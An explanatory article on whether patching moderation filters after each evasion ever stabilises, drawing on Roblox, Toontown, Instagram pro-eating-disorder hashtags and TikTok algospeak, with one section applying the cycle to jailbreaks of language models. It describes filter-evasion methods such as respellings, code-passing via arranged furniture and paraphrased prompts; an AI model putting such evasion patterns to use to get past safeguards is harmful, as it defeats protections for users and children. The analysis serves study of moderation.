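# Does patching a moderation filter after each evasion ever reach a stable state?

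## What is reactive patching, and what would it mean for it to converge?

Reactive patching means changing a filter after someone has got forbidden content past it, to block the method that person used. Operators of chat services, social networks and AI systems all do it, and in each case people who still want to get the content through look for another way. Any way of getting forbidden content past a filter is an *evasion*, and a place where an evasion works is a *hole*. Moderators have argued for decades about whether the contest ever settles down, and researchers have lately begun to study it with mathematical models and experiments. "Settles down" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them may not be evidence for another.

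### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a social network bans the word "sex" by adding it to a list, and its filter hides any post that contains a listed word. Some users still want to discuss sex, for reasons ranging from health advice to solicitation. One of them writes "seggs", which is not on the list, so the post goes through. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper about research on hate speech, lists "seggs" and "unalive" (to kill, or suicide) as examples of *algospeak*, wording that people adopt to get past automated moderation.

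Others copy the spelling because doing so takes almost no effort. Smith (2016), in *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*, quotes the YouTube presenter Tom Scott on how this works in a classroom, where one pupil learns how to evade the filter and "every one of their friends does too". Two friends can use a private code for years without anyone objecting, but a spelling that thousands of people use will sooner or later reach somebody who complains. The operator reads the complaint and adds "seggs" to the list. Posts with that spelling disappear, their writers notice, and one of them tries something else.

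The list now has one more entry, which closes one hole. But a filter that visibly blocks some messages also shows users which ones it lets through. Roblox, a games platform popular with children, has long replaced forbidden text with hash marks. *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (Roblox, 2026) explains that the marks help users understand what they may not type. The marks are just as helpful to users who are testing variants to find one the filter misses.

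In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik and Hasan (2026) collected about two million chat messages from four Roblox games and read the full chat histories of 94 users whose messages the filter had already masked. After a block, these users respelled the word, swapped letters for digits, spread a phrase over several lines, or tried one version after another until something got through. They call this a "sustained adversarial cycle". Because they chose users with at least seven masked messages each, the study is good evidence of how persistent users behave, but it can't show how many ordinary users give up after their first masked message.

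### Blocklists, allowlists and classifiers

What a patch actually changes depends on the kind of filter.

A *blocklist* is a list of forbidden items, and everything not on it is allowed. The definition from NIST, the US standards agency, adds that the list must be documented and its entries chosen as a matter of policy. Blocklists typically fail by omission, because nobody can list a spelling before someone thinks of it, and some harmful exchanges contain nothing to list. For example, Kaushik and Hasan found that Roblox's moderation caught isolated explicit terms but missed harm that built up over a conversation through individually innocuous lines.

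An *allowlist* reverses the default by forbidding everything not on the list. Respelling doesn't get around it, because neither "sex" nor "seggs" is on the list. But users can still combine allowed words into objectionable sentences. When Disney tested a chat system built from safe words in 1996, a fourteen-year-old took only minutes to write an obscene sentence about a giraffe and a rabbit, according to Techdirt's *Creating Family Friendly Chat More Difficult Than Imagined* (2020). An allowlist also limits people to saying what its designers foresaw they might want to say.

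A *classifier* is a program trained on examples to judge whether a message or request is forbidden. It typically produces a score, and the filter blocks anything that scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more forbidden messages but also more harmless ones. Classifiers can recognise a spelling that no one has listed if it resembles something in the training examples, but they tend to make mistakes on unfamiliar material. Roblox reports that its small, fast models were poor at finding terms that were still evolving, while extremely large models were too slow for live chat and often blocked more harmless messages. The company now uses the small models first and sends only the uncertain cases to the large ones.

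These differences affect whether patches accumulate. Adding an entry to a blocklist leaves every earlier entry in force, so the filter can only get stricter until someone deletes an entry. Retraining a classifier changes how it classifies many messages at once. Retraining on one reported evasion may make it block many similar ones, which no single blocklist entry could do, but may also make it miss something it used to catch. *Retention* means that an evasion, once blocked, stays blocked through later changes. A blocklist provides this almost automatically, but with a classifier the operator has to check for it.

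### False positives and the Scunthorpe problem

A *false positive* is harmless content that a filter blocks. In the best-known case, from April 1996, Doug Blackie tried to open an account with the internet provider AOL, but the registration program rejected the name of his English town, Scunthorpe, because its second to fifth letters spell an obscenity. RISKS Digest (1996) reported that he found the program would accept "Sconthorpe". In a statement to the local newspaper, which Smith reproduces, an AOL spokeswoman said, "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense", and that technicians were working to remove the block.

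The *Scunthorpe problem* has since become the general name for blocking innocent words because they contain a banned string. Patching makes the problem worse because every string an operator adds to a blocklist may also occur inside innocent words, and the short strings that catch the most variants occur inside the most words. The problem has also been hard to eliminate. Smith notes that Google's SafeSearch was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society in 2004, and that in 2016, twenty years after the AOL incident, Facebook let a band post about its Scunthorpe concert but would not let it pay to promote the post.

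False positives can produce the variants that a filter is supposed to suppress, without anyone trying to evade it. In 2020 Twitter's filter kept the surname of Dominic Cummings, an adviser to the British prime minister, out of the site's trending topics. Misspellings such as #cummnings trended instead, as Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again* records, and the site's auto-complete contributed by suggesting them to people who had started to type the name correctly.

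Correcting a false positive also loosens the filter. If an operator deletes a rule because it blocks the name "Scunthorpe", the filter also lets through whatever else that rule blocked. Exempting only the town's name still adds a permitted string that someone can misuse.

### The same cycle in language models

A *large language model* is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to generate, translate or summarise language. Chatbots are a familiar example. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and may also filter inputs and outputs and track use after release. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* summarises this layered approach. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. Someone might use one to get instructions for building weapons, an example given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Some jailbreaks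 work for only one request, while a *universal* jailbreak opens a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The cycle is the same as with the banned word, except that users now reword an entire request, which may run to many pages and may draw on earlier conversation or on documents that the model reads. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) points out that blocking one prompt may leave its paraphrases working.

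### Four things that "converge" can mean

The *attack surface* is the set of all possible evasions against a given system, and *coverage* is the part of that set that the current defence blocks.

The most demanding meaning is *full coverage*, which means that from some moment on, no evasion in the attack surface works. This requires the surface to stop growing, and it is much easier if the surface is small. If players in a game can only choose from fifty prepared phrases, one person could check them all in an afternoon. With free typing, ten lower-case letters can form about 141 trillion strings. Only a tiny fraction of these would remind anyone of the banned word, but no operator can go through them all to find out which.

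Much less demanding is *eventual repair*: the operator closes every hole it learns of within a finite time and for good, although at any moment other holes are open. An example that Majumdar and Chavan use to separate this from full coverage carries over easily to spellings. Number the possible spellings 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and let the operator block one per day, in order. Spelling 400 stops working on day 400 and never works again. On that same day spelling 401 works perfectly well, and so do infinitely many others. Every individual hole gets its patch and the filter is never free of holes. (The formal model that this comes from asks for more, namely that every hole has some continuing chance of discovery. A hole that nobody ever reports does not count against eventual repair as defined here, which is a good reason not to be too impressed by it.)

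"Eventual" also has no time limit. *P2Patch* (2026), a study of repairs to ordinary software, tested official fixes for known security flaws and found attack paths that the fixes had left open. Developers later closed fourteen of these gaps, the slowest nine and a half years after the original fix. A repair that slow still satisfies the definition, even though it leaves users exposed in the meantime.

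The number of holes open today may matter more to an operator than what happens to any one of them. In a *steady state*, holes open as fast as the operator closes them, so the number of open holes stays roughly level. Suppose that users find ten new holes a week and that the operator closes a fifth of the open ones in the same time. With fewer than fifty open, the operator closes fewer than ten a week and the number rises. With more than fifty open, the number falls, so it settles at fifty. Doubling the closing rate to two fifths halves that level to twenty-five but does not bring it to zero. A steady state can therefore be good or bad, depending on its level and on what people can do with the holes. Fifty working jailbreaks for weapons instructions would be much worse than fifty spellings of a swear word that the filter misses.

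The fourth meaning is *deterrence*, in which most people who would otherwise evade the filter stop trying, however many holes remain, because finding and using an evasion is too much trouble for what they gain. Searching takes effort, and a disguise that fools the filter may also baffle the audience. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured this second difficulty by disguising twenty sentences of COVID-19 misinformation in seven ways and at five strengths, then testing whether language models could detect the misinformation and recover the original words. With GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, getting half the sentences past detection took about 2.7 code words per sentence, but a single code word was enough to cut correct recovery to 40%. Sentences disguised with unfamiliar spellings stayed mostly readable, but the model still flagged more than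 80% of them at the heaviest setting.

So on this test the evader had to choose between evading the filter and being understood. But the readers were models, and people who share a slang can understand much more heavily disguised text than outsiders can, as the paper acknowledges. Regular users of "seggs," for example, understand it without the moment's thought its first readers needed.

There is a little direct evidence on whether people stop trying. Roblox reports that in experiments, warnings and time-outs in text chat reduced filtered messages by 5% and penalties from abuse reports by 6%. Fewer filtered messages could mean only that users got better at evading the filter, but the fall in penalties makes it more likely that some of them behaved better. Both effects are far too small to suggest that most people stop trying.

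### Three ways to fail

Under *endless novelty*, people find new holes faster than the operator closes old ones, so the number of open holes keeps growing. In the steady state, people also keep finding new holes, but the operator closes holes as fast as they appear. In the example above, the operator always closed a fifth of the open holes, so it made more repairs as the list grew. If its staff can make only eight repairs a week however long the list gets, and people find ten new holes a week, the backlog grows by two every week.

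Software security offers some reason to take that version seriously. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) argues that the effort needed to find flaws has fallen faster than the effort needed to fix them, and that automated repair clears the easy cases first, leaving a queue increasingly made up of hard ones. New evasions can also come through channels the filter doesn't cover. The game designer Randy Farmer described on the blog Habitat Chronicles how *World of Warcraft* installed a text filter against sellers of game money who were spamming the chat. It worked for a few days, until the spammers switched from chat text to making gnome characters fall from the sky, which a text filter couldn't stop.

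*Reopening* is the failure of retention, in which a later change to the filter, or to the system it protects, makes closed holes exploitable again. It is easy to overlook because, as Majumdar and Chavan observe, a test for an old flaw may still be in the database after the defence has begun to fail it again. They also cite research showing that further training of a language model can disrupt its earlier safety training, even if the developer made the change for unrelated reasons. An operator in this position can keep patching indefinitely and close the same holes several times.

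The last failure is *overblocking*, in which the operator closes holes only by blocking so much harmless content that the service loses its use. This can look like success on a chart of evasions, since blocking everything also stops every evasion. Roblox has done roughly that in one country. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reported in November that the company had disabled chat entirely in the United Arab Emirates. By the same account, the platform can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English. Disabling chat in the Emirates stops all such attempts there, but it also stops every harmless message.

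## What happened when children's online games tried to filter chat?

Companies that run children's online games have tried nearly every level of chat restriction, from filtered free typing to no chat at all. Much of what people repeat about the early attempts comes from one blog post, Habitat Chronicles' *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (2007). In it, Randy Farmer, who had helped build the early virtual worlds Habitat and WorldsAway, recalls advising Disney from 1996 onwards.

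### Safe words and movable blocks

Disney was then considering HercWorld, an online world to go with its film *Hercules*, and asked Farmer's company how to make it safe. Disney's standard was that nobody should harass a child, even one who didn't notice. The consultants answered that no chat system could meet this standard without exorbitant spending on moderators.

Someone from Disney suggested a sentence builder with a limited vocabulary of safe words. The project's manager objected because he had tried one at a previous employer, for a children's world called KA-Worlds. The team there had spent several weeks building drop-down menus that held only basic grammar and harmless nouns, such as cars and animals. When they had a fourteen-year-old boy try it, he composed the sentence about the giraffe and the rabbit within minutes. The menus excluded every forbidden word, but users still controlled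 what their sentences meant. (Techdirt's retelling places this test at Disney, but in Farmer's version Disney only heard about it.)

So HercWorld would have no chat at all. But its designers wanted children to push Roman columns and blocks around to solve puzzles and make shapes. Farmer, a consultant, pointed out in the planning meeting that players would arrange them into greetings, swear words and phone numbers. Disney never built HercWorld, so the prediction was never tested.

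Farmer's company later built a small chat service for Zoog Disney, a block of television programmes for pre-teens. Users could choose only from dozens of complete sentences, which removed the freedom the boy had exploited. Farmer mentions no evasions, but the service ran for only about six months and he doubts it was ever popular, so it was a weak test.

### Toontown's fixed phrases and secret codes

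*Toontown Online*, a Disney game for children aged seven and over, went back to complete sentences. *Entering the Tooniverse* (Doyle, 2025) dates the game to June 2003. That October, three of the game's designers described its chat system, SpeedChat, in *Building a Massively Multiplayer Game for the Million* (Mine, Shochet and Hughston, 2003). Players picked whole phrases from nested menus, which changed with what each player was doing in the game, and the software encrypted the phrases so that hackers couldn't substitute their own. The designers had feared that players would find this too restrictive, but most of the feedback was positive, partly because nobody had to spell anything and newcomers didn't run into jargon.

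Real friends could talk more freely through a second system, Secret Friends. A player obtained a password in the game and gave it to an acquaintance outside the game, for example by phone or email. Once the acquaintance entered it, the two could type to each other. Each password worked only once and expired after 48 hours, and Disney set a fixed limit on how many secret friends a player could have. Its servers also filtered the typed chat for profanity and kept logs in case somebody complained. But the main protection was that strangers who met in the game would be unable to exchange passwords. Mine and colleagues stated that there was "no way to swap passwords in game".

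Players found several ways to pass codes to strangers. By Farmer's account, soon after the launch Disney gave players houses with furniture that they could rearrange. Two strangers would meet in one of these houses, and the owner would arrange the furniture or pictures into the shape of one character of the code at a time. The visitor wrote each character down and confirmed it with a SpeedChat phrase. The 48-hour limit didn't stop them, because they were online together. Farmer also mentions people posting codes on message boards. Making each code single-use helped more against this, because only the first reader to try a code could use it.

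Farmer had heard of the furniture method secondhand, but there is other evidence for it. Schneier (2007), in *Ubiquity of Communication*, quotes instructions that one player wrote for others, and describes further methods that used gestures and the fixed phrases themselves. According to the instructions, players with a lot of picture frames in their houses were usually looking for secret friends. If so, the practice was common enough to have its own recognisable sign. It is unclear exactly when players discovered the method, but the instructions were online by June 2007, within four years of the launch, and Farmer's wording suggests that players discovered it much sooner.

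Disney handled character names better than chat. During testing, Mine and colleagues found it impossible to write an automatic filter that adequately kept out inappropriate names. The game therefore offered a name generator with several million harmless combinations, and anyone who wanted to invent a name had to wait for an employee to approve it. Manual approval is feasible for names because each player needs only one, but not for every line of a live conversation.

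### Does any shared world let people communicate?

Farmer concluded that "customers will always find a way to connect with each other", and people often cite Toontown as proof that filtering communication is futile. This is partly right, because a player who can change something another player sees can send a signal, and two people who agree on what the signals mean can send any message, given enough time.

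The codes that unlocked Disney's full chat system were short enough for players to pass even when they could communicate very little at a time. The player instructions that Schneier quotes use a made-up code of six characters, each a letter or digit. There are 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, such codes, so passing one takes the equivalent of about 31 yes-or-no signals. Two players who had assigned a SpeedChat phrase to each letter and digit could have done it in six phrases. Holding an ordinary conversation this way would be tedious, which is presumably why players used these methods to pass codes and then switched to the keyboard.

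It could have used a physical object as the secret. A reader commenting on Schneier's post described a Barbie world, run by the toymaker Mattel, in which a child could unlock free chat with a friend only by plugging the friend's doll-shaped music player into her own computer. Children could not have shared that key by spelling it out in picture frames. The commenter expected them to find another way round it, and they may have.

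Players could also learn the convention from an ordinary web page that Disney didn't control. An operator that judges its filter only by what happens inside the game will miss this.

None of this shows how much abuse remained. Measuring that would require knowing how many children gave codes to strangers, what those strangers then wrote, and how this compared with a game that allowed open chat from the start. Disney's chat logs might have answered some of these questions, but Farmer's account contains no counts. He was a consultant whose warnings had proved right, recalling events eleven years after the first meeting, and he heard the story of the fourteen-year-old from someone else. The successful evasions made the story worth telling, so it leaves out any child who tried SpeedChat, found nothing rude to say and went off to play. The account is good evidence that particular holes existed,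 but a handful of cases cannot support the word "always".

Disney later added SpeedChat Plus, which let players type, but only using words from an approved dictionary. Like any allowlist, it blocked respellings but not the combinations of polite words that had defeated KA-Worlds. If a dictionary includes the names of the digits, players can also spell out phone numbers. Kaushik and Hasan recorded a Roblox user who switched to writing numbers as words after the filter masked some digits. There seems to be no published record of how soon or how often Toontown's players used either method.

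### How Roblox keeps up with new spellings

Roblox lets people type freely and operates on a far larger scale. *How Roblox Uses AI to Moderate Content on a Massive Scale* (Roblox, 2025) reports 6.1 billion chat messages a day and estimates that checking content by hand at that volume and speed would take hundreds of thousands of moderators. When the platform was small, human reviewers, including its founder, did this work. The company then built a filter from written rules, and around 2020 added one based on a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

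Roblox still uses rules and can add one within minutes when a news event produces something new to block, whereas retraining a model takes longer. The models are used to catch a wider range of messages, because much of what the company wants to stop contains no forbidden word. ROOST, an organisation that distributes open-source safety tools, gives the example of one user asking another "What school do you go to". The question contains no personal information, but a safety team would want to know about it.

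*Open Sourcing Roblox PII Classifier* (Roblox, 2025) explains how the company finds new evasions of its filter for personally identifiable information (PII), such as phone numbers and account names on other services. One method looks for users whom the filter blocked in some conversations but not in later ones. Some of them will have given up, but others will have found a wording that works, so staff label the later conversations and add them to the training data. Moderators also try to beat the filter themselves, language models generate variations on their attempts, and whatever gets through also goes into the training data. Roblox therefore doesn't have to wait for a complaint, and it can patch some evasions before any user thinks of them. Even so, the company writes that users "continuously find new ways to bypass filters", which sounds much more like a steady state of evasion and patching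 than full coverage.

Its error figures are impressive but hard to interpret. On an internal test in English, the classifier caught 98% of the conversations that contained potential PII and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. This is probably the source of the 98% that Al Shouk reported. At Roblox's scale, even a small error rate affects many messages. If, for illustration, one message in a thousand were an attempt to share personal information, there would be about six million attempts a day, and a filter that catches 98% would miss about 120,000 of them. In March 2026 Roblox reported that sending uncertain cases to larger models had cut missed PII by a factor of twenty. It did not publish the original number of misses, so the current number is unknown.

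The first version of the classifier had an F1 score of 94% on Roblox's English test. (F1 is high only if a filter both catches most of the real cases and raises few false alarms.) In the documentation for version 2, Roblox gives the first version 63% on a "refreshed" internal test and the new one 91%. Some of the drop from 94% to 63% may come from new evasions, but the company had also changed the test. It gave the old model only one speaker's messages, while the new model could also see what the other people in the conversation had written. The scores therefore don't show how much of the drop, if any, came from new evasions.

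Independent evidence is scarce. In Kaushik and Hasan's recordings from 2024 and 2025, the filter had masked something in 88,273 chat lines, or 4.3% of the total. Roblox estimates that its systems detected violations in as little as 0.01% of the text, audio and images that users uploaded between February and December 2024. Both figures may be right, because the recordings cover only four popular role-playing games and Roblox may not count every masked word as a violation.

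To find what the filter had missed, the researchers used a language model to flag suspicious conversations, then read 440 of them. They judged 322 to be unsafe, including cases of sexual solicitation and of users arranging to continue on other services. The model missed more than a quarter of the unsafe conversations in a test with known answers, so the researchers treat their findings as a lower bound. Serious abuse did get past the filter, but the sample can't show how often, because the researchers chose conversations to cover every type of harm and stopped when they saw nothing new. The recordings also predate the March 2026 changes, so they can't show whether the new filter would have caught the same messages.

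Somewhat surprisingly, they suggest going back to simple pattern matching for altered spellings, with regularly updated lists of slang. This would be cheaper than a language model and perhaps more accurate. The slower, more capable models would be saved for detecting grooming and for checking users whose messages the filter has already masked many times. A small number of users accounted for most of the masked messages, so this would focus effort on the people most likely to keep trying to get past the filter.

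### Restricting who may chat with whom

Roblox now also limits who can chat with whom, which doesn't depend on recognising any message. *Roblox Requires Age Checks for Communication* (Roblox, 2025) announced in November 2025 that anyone who wanted to chat would have to pass a facial age check, in which software estimates age from a video of the user's face. The requirement began in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands in December and, according to Roblox's *A New Era of Safety* (2026), extended to the rest of the world in January. By default, users can chat only with their own age group and the groups next to it, so a nine-year-old can talk to a fifteen-year-old but not to an adult.

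Roblox, like Toontown, makes an exception for people who know each other. Users aged 13 and over can add "Trusted Connections" from outside their age range, and Roblox also relaxes its filter on personal information between teenagers who have verified each other in this way. A stranger who wants to reach a child now has a reason to try to get past the age check or become a Trusted Connection, and neither requires finding a new spelling that the filter misses.

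In its 2026 reply to Ofcom, the British communications regulator, Roblox acknowledged some ways around its age checks, such as using someone else's account or sharing a device with a sibling or an adult. The company looks for behaviour that doesn't fit a user's recorded age and may then ask for another check. Even without evasion, the software's age estimates for users under eighteen are off by 1.4 years on average, and the age groups are only a few years wide. A nineteen-year-old whom it takes for seventeen could chat with thirteen-year-olds.

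When Ofcom asked what difference the checks had made, Roblox replied that it was still assessing their effect. In August, Moon (2026) reported in *Roblox vows to make changes after Australian regulator found yet more child safety lapses* that the Australian regulator had found that adults could still contact children on the platform. Age checks for chat had by then been compulsory in Australia for eight months. The finding alone doesn't show whether adults were getting past the checks or using a route the checks don't cover.

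Roblox has gone further for children aged five to eight, whose new accounts have all communication turned off unless a parent turns it on. ABC7 San Francisco's *Roblox launches 3 age-based account tiers worldwide* (2026) describes the new accounts, introduced in June, as part of a crackdown on communication between users. Disney planned something close to this for HercWorld, and Farmer's objection about the blocks applies to any Roblox game in which these children can move objects where other players can see them.

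## What happened when social networks blocked hashtags and words?

In 2012 several social networks blocked some of the hashtags that strangers used to find one another's posts. This was a narrower restriction than Roblox's age checks, because people could still talk to whomever they liked.

Press coverage prompted the social networks to act. In February 2012, HuffPost's *THE HUNGER BLOGS* described a circle of teenage girls on the blogging site Tumblr who shared photographs of emaciated women and advice on eating less. Researchers call such material *pro-eating-disorder*, or pro-ED, because it presents an eating disorder as a way of life rather than an illness. The girls had sought out these posts and had little reason to report them, so someone outside the group had to draw attention to them. Two weeks after the article, Tumblr announced a policy against such blogs. Other publications then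 criticised Pinterest, and by May Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram had all announced restrictions, as Gerrard (2018) recounts in *Beyond the hashtag*.

In April, Instagram adopted new guidelines, quoted in Time's *Instagram Bans Thinspo Content*, under which it would disable without warning any account that urged people to embrace an eating disorder. Posts that raised awareness or supported recovery were still welcome. Instagram also made several hashtags unsearchable. A hashtag is a word marked with # that users attach to posts so that others can find them by searching for it. A search for #proanorexia now returned nothing, while for some other tags Instagram displayed a warning before the results. Users could still attach the restricted tags to their pictures. Unless Instagram also closed the account, the pictures stayed up, and users lost only the ability to find them by searching for a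 blocked tag.

Soon after the bans, BuzzFeed News' *Here's How Social Media "Thinspiration" Bans Are Actually Working Out* found over 300,000 photographs under the still-available tag #ana, short for "anorexia". Ana is also a common first name, so blocking the tag completely would have hidden unrelated posts, as in the Scunthorpe problem.

### Forty spellings for each restricted tag

The best evidence on what users did after the blocks comes from *#thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016), a study of about 2.5 million Instagram posts from January 2011 to November 2014. The title is one of the variant spellings of #thighgap that the study found.

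Instagram had blocked searches for many of the tags that Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) wanted for *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, so they had to start from nine unblocked tags related to eating disorders. They collected posts under these tags for thirty days and listed the 222 most popular pro-ED tags that appeared in them. They removed ambiguous tags, such as #fat, and tags about recovery, then used the remaining 72 to gather 6.5 million posts. They checked the 200 most popular tags in this collection by hand and found seventeen that Instagram had either blocked or put behind a warning. For each of the seventeen, they wrote search patterns that matched many possible spellings, then went through the matches by hand and kept those with the same meaning. This left 672 variants, and the 2.5 million posts are those with at least one variant or original tag.

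Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) reports an average of about forty variants per tag, with 107 for #thighgap. The variants grew more complex over time. Posts with the variants drew 15 to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags, and they mentioned self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often.

Stewart and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, used the same posts to measure how far each variant was from its original. They counted the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, "anoreksya" is at a distance of three from "anorexia" because the x is replaced with a k, an s is inserted and the i is replaced with a y. Over the period, variants at distances of three and four became much more common, while those at a distance of one became slightly less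 so.

A good part of the increase in distance from the original spellings may come from a few tags that caught on, and not from hundreds of users inventing ever stranger spellings. At a distance of one, the three most common variants include "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders", ordinary English that people might type without thinking about a filter. At distances of three and four, the most common tags are versions of one innocuous-looking phrase with the digits 123 on the end. If spellings had drifted gradually as Instagram blocked each one, we would expect more variants at a distance of two, but these appear in only 2% of posts, against about 10% each for distances of three and four.

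### Why newcomers used the strangest spellings

Members who had posted their first pro-ED tag less than ten weeks earlier used variants more often than established members did, and their variants were further from the standard spellings. As members stayed, they moved back toward the standard spellings, while new arrivals kept moving the community's average away from them. Stewart and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on beer forums, where people adopted the slang in use when they joined and kept using it as fashions changed. The differences among pro-ED members are small. For example, those who were active for at least ten weeks in total were only 4.33% more likely to use a variant than those who were active for less time.

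Stewart and colleagues offer three explanations. Newcomers may use extreme spellings to prove that they belong, or to claim a tag as their own. Or the apparent newcomers may be earlier members who returned under another name after Instagram closed their accounts, and so had good reason to be careful with spelling. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because Instagram did not reveal when members had joined.

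A simpler possibility is that newcomers needed hashtags more than established members did. A tag helps strangers find a post, and someone with no followers depends on strangers. Once a member has followers, they can see her posts whatever tag she uses, so a blocked tag matters much less to her. This would explain why established members went back to spellings that Instagram had restricted. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

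### Did the ban cause the variants?

Twitter did not restrict these hashtags, so Stewart and colleagues used it for comparison. They found 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained one of the original tags or a variant. Only 15% of the tweets had a variant, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts, and only 23 of those 608 tweets had a variant that differed from the original by more than one letter. After April 2012, the share of posts with variants rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram, with no statistically significant change on Twitter.

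This is decent evidence that the ban caused the respelling, but not proof. The two sites had different users, and the Twitter sample covers only three months before the ban, which is a short baseline. The researchers collected the Instagram posts in late 2014, so any posts that Instagram or its users had deleted by then are missing. If posts with the original tags were more likely to be deleted, the sample exaggerates how common the variants were.

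These studies also don't trace each round of blocking and evasion, which would require knowing when Instagram blocked each variant and what its users switched to afterwards. Instagram published no complete list of blocked terms, and Gerrard cites research from 2016 showing that the list changed from day to day. The growth in variants could be a response to years of repeated patching or a fashion set off by one large ban.

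The Georgia Tech release goes further and says in its headline that banning words makes matters worse. Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, explains there that someone searching for a tag before the ban would find only that tag, but afterwards would see dozens of similar ones, and so more posts. This is plausible, but the people who learned new spellings may already have been the most committed members, with the most attentive friends and the most severe illness. In that case their posts would have attracted more likes and mentioned self-harm more often even without a ban.

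Stewart and colleagues partly checked this by comparing posts by the same member and allowing for the number of tags on each. Now the presence of a variant made no detectable difference by itself. More distant spellings went with slightly more likes but no more comments, whereas adding more tags of any kind went with substantially more of both. Most of the 15 to 30% gap may therefore come from who was posting and how many tags they used. (The model explains only a small part of the variation in likes, so it doesn't settle the matter either.)

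A ban could also lead users to invent more spellings and still reduce the amount of harmful material, or the number of people who come across it. Measuring that would require knowing how much pro-ED material Instagram would have had without the ban.

### What happened where moderation stayed weak

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of what happens under looser moderation. It compares discussions of eating disorders in 2.6 million tweets from late 2022 and early 2023, 14,816 TikTok videos and posts from 46 Reddit forums. Twitter moderated the subject loosely, while TikTok redirected searches for some eating disorder terms to mental health resources, and Reddit had banned whole pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018. The researchers found openly pro-anorexia hashtags on Twitter, and tight groups of users who mostly reposted one another. Discussions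 on TikTok and Reddit were more about recovery and more closely linked to ordinary talk about diet and fitness.

So strict moderation may do considerable good even if people keep inventing spellings. But Lerman and colleagues collected the tweets and the TikTok videos by searching for the same list of known terms. If moderation had driven TikTok's pro-anorexia users to words the researchers didn't know, the search would have missed those users and made TikTok look cleaner than it was. The Reddit results are less affected by this problem because the researchers drew random posts from whole forums. For TikTok, they also analysed only the text that accompanied the videos, not the videos themselves.

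They did find misspelled tags on TikTok, such as #anarecovry and #edrecocery, but the videos under them were about recovery. People trying to get well were apparently dodging a filter meant for people encouraging illness. An operator who treats odd spelling as a sign of bad intent would block these users too.

### Doing without hashtags

Research that starts from hashtags misses people who have stopped using them. Gerrard tried to find these people. On Instagram she searched account names and profile texts instead of tags, and found that this returned results for terms such as "proana" that Instagram restricted as hashtags. She identified 96 accounts this way, 74 of them public. On Tumblr she followed topics related to eating disorders and chose 50 of the blogs the site then suggested.

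Only 779 of the 2,612 posts Gerrard examined had hashtags. Members recognised one another through shorthand in their profiles and the style of their pictures. Many also wrote that they were "not-pro-anything", which she reads as a message to moderators, and some announced a back-up account in case they lost the main one. She argues that people dropped hashtags because they knew platforms were watching them.

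Her own figures make this less certain. About 35% of the Instagram posts had hashtags but only 22% of the Tumblr posts did, and Tumblr did not block searches for any tag. It showed an offer of support that users could scroll past to reach the results. If blocking had driven people away from hashtags, we would expect fewer of them on Instagram. The two sites differ in other ways, though, and she selected accounts differently on each. There is also no figure for the same communities before 2012 or for ordinary users, and many people may never have bothered with tags.

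Gerrard has stronger evidence on how people can find the posts without searching. Although the companies had restricted search, their software kept recommending the same material. Gerrard didn't post anything or follow any individual user, but after she had browsed and saved some pro-ED material, Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest began to recommend more of it. Pinterest emailed her such suggestions almost daily. When she chose to follow the topic "bulimia" on Tumblr, the site showed her an automated message promising "all the best things about bulimia" directly below the notice offering help.

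Gerrard suggests that blocking hashtags mainly protects people who are curious but not yet involved. That would make blocking a useful deterrent, since a teenager who searches once and finds nothing may give up, while an established member doesn't need to search.

### Code words on TikTok

The hashtag variants were mostly misspellings of a word that everybody in the community already knew. TikTok users also replace words altogether. "Unalive" for "kill" is the standard example of algospeak, though it wasn't coined to evade TikTok's moderation. In Illinois Public Media's *From cool to selfie to slay*, the linguist Adam Aleksic traces it to a Spider-Man meme from 2013 and a Roblox meme from 2018. He says people discussing mental health on TikTok then adopted it because the site suppresses videos containing "kill".

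In the summer of 2022, nineteen TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada explained to researchers why they used such words. Several had worked out their rules by posting videos and, when one disappeared, guessing which word had caused it. Many made videos about sex education or gay and lesbian life, and thought that TikTok removed harmless posts because its software took words out of context. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, had lost a video after writing "harassment" in it.

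The interviewees thought that substitutes stopped working over time. Swapping letters for digits failed fairly quickly, while entirely new words lasted longer. Some moved on to emojis, whispered the risky word or replaced it with a gesture. Daniel Klug, one of the researchers behind the interviews, describes the same pattern in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*. "The platform learns," he says, and people move to new codes.

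However, these creators could see only what happened to their own videos. Someone who writes "seggs" and keeps her video may credit the spelling, even if TikTok would have left the video up anyway. The researchers also recruited creators because they used algospeak, so the study left out people who kept using the plain word without trouble.

One piece of evidence doesn't depend on the creators' impressions. To find people to interview, the researchers searched TikTok for seventy known code words and emojis. Three searches returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a helpline number. Two of the three were joking sound-alikes for "suicide" and the third was one for "weed". So TikTok had recognised some codes and blocked them in search, but "unalive", which was also on the list, still brought up videos. (A search that works doesn't prove that TikTok recommends those videos as widely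 as others.)

### Avoiding words that nobody may be blocking

TikTok publishes no list of banned words, so creators guess which words cause trouble and pass on folk knowledge, as PBS's *Is social media censorship unaliving language?* explains. In a BBC article that The Star republished as *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), a YouTube spokesman says that the site "does not have a list of banned or restricted words", and Meta and TikTok call the idea a myth.

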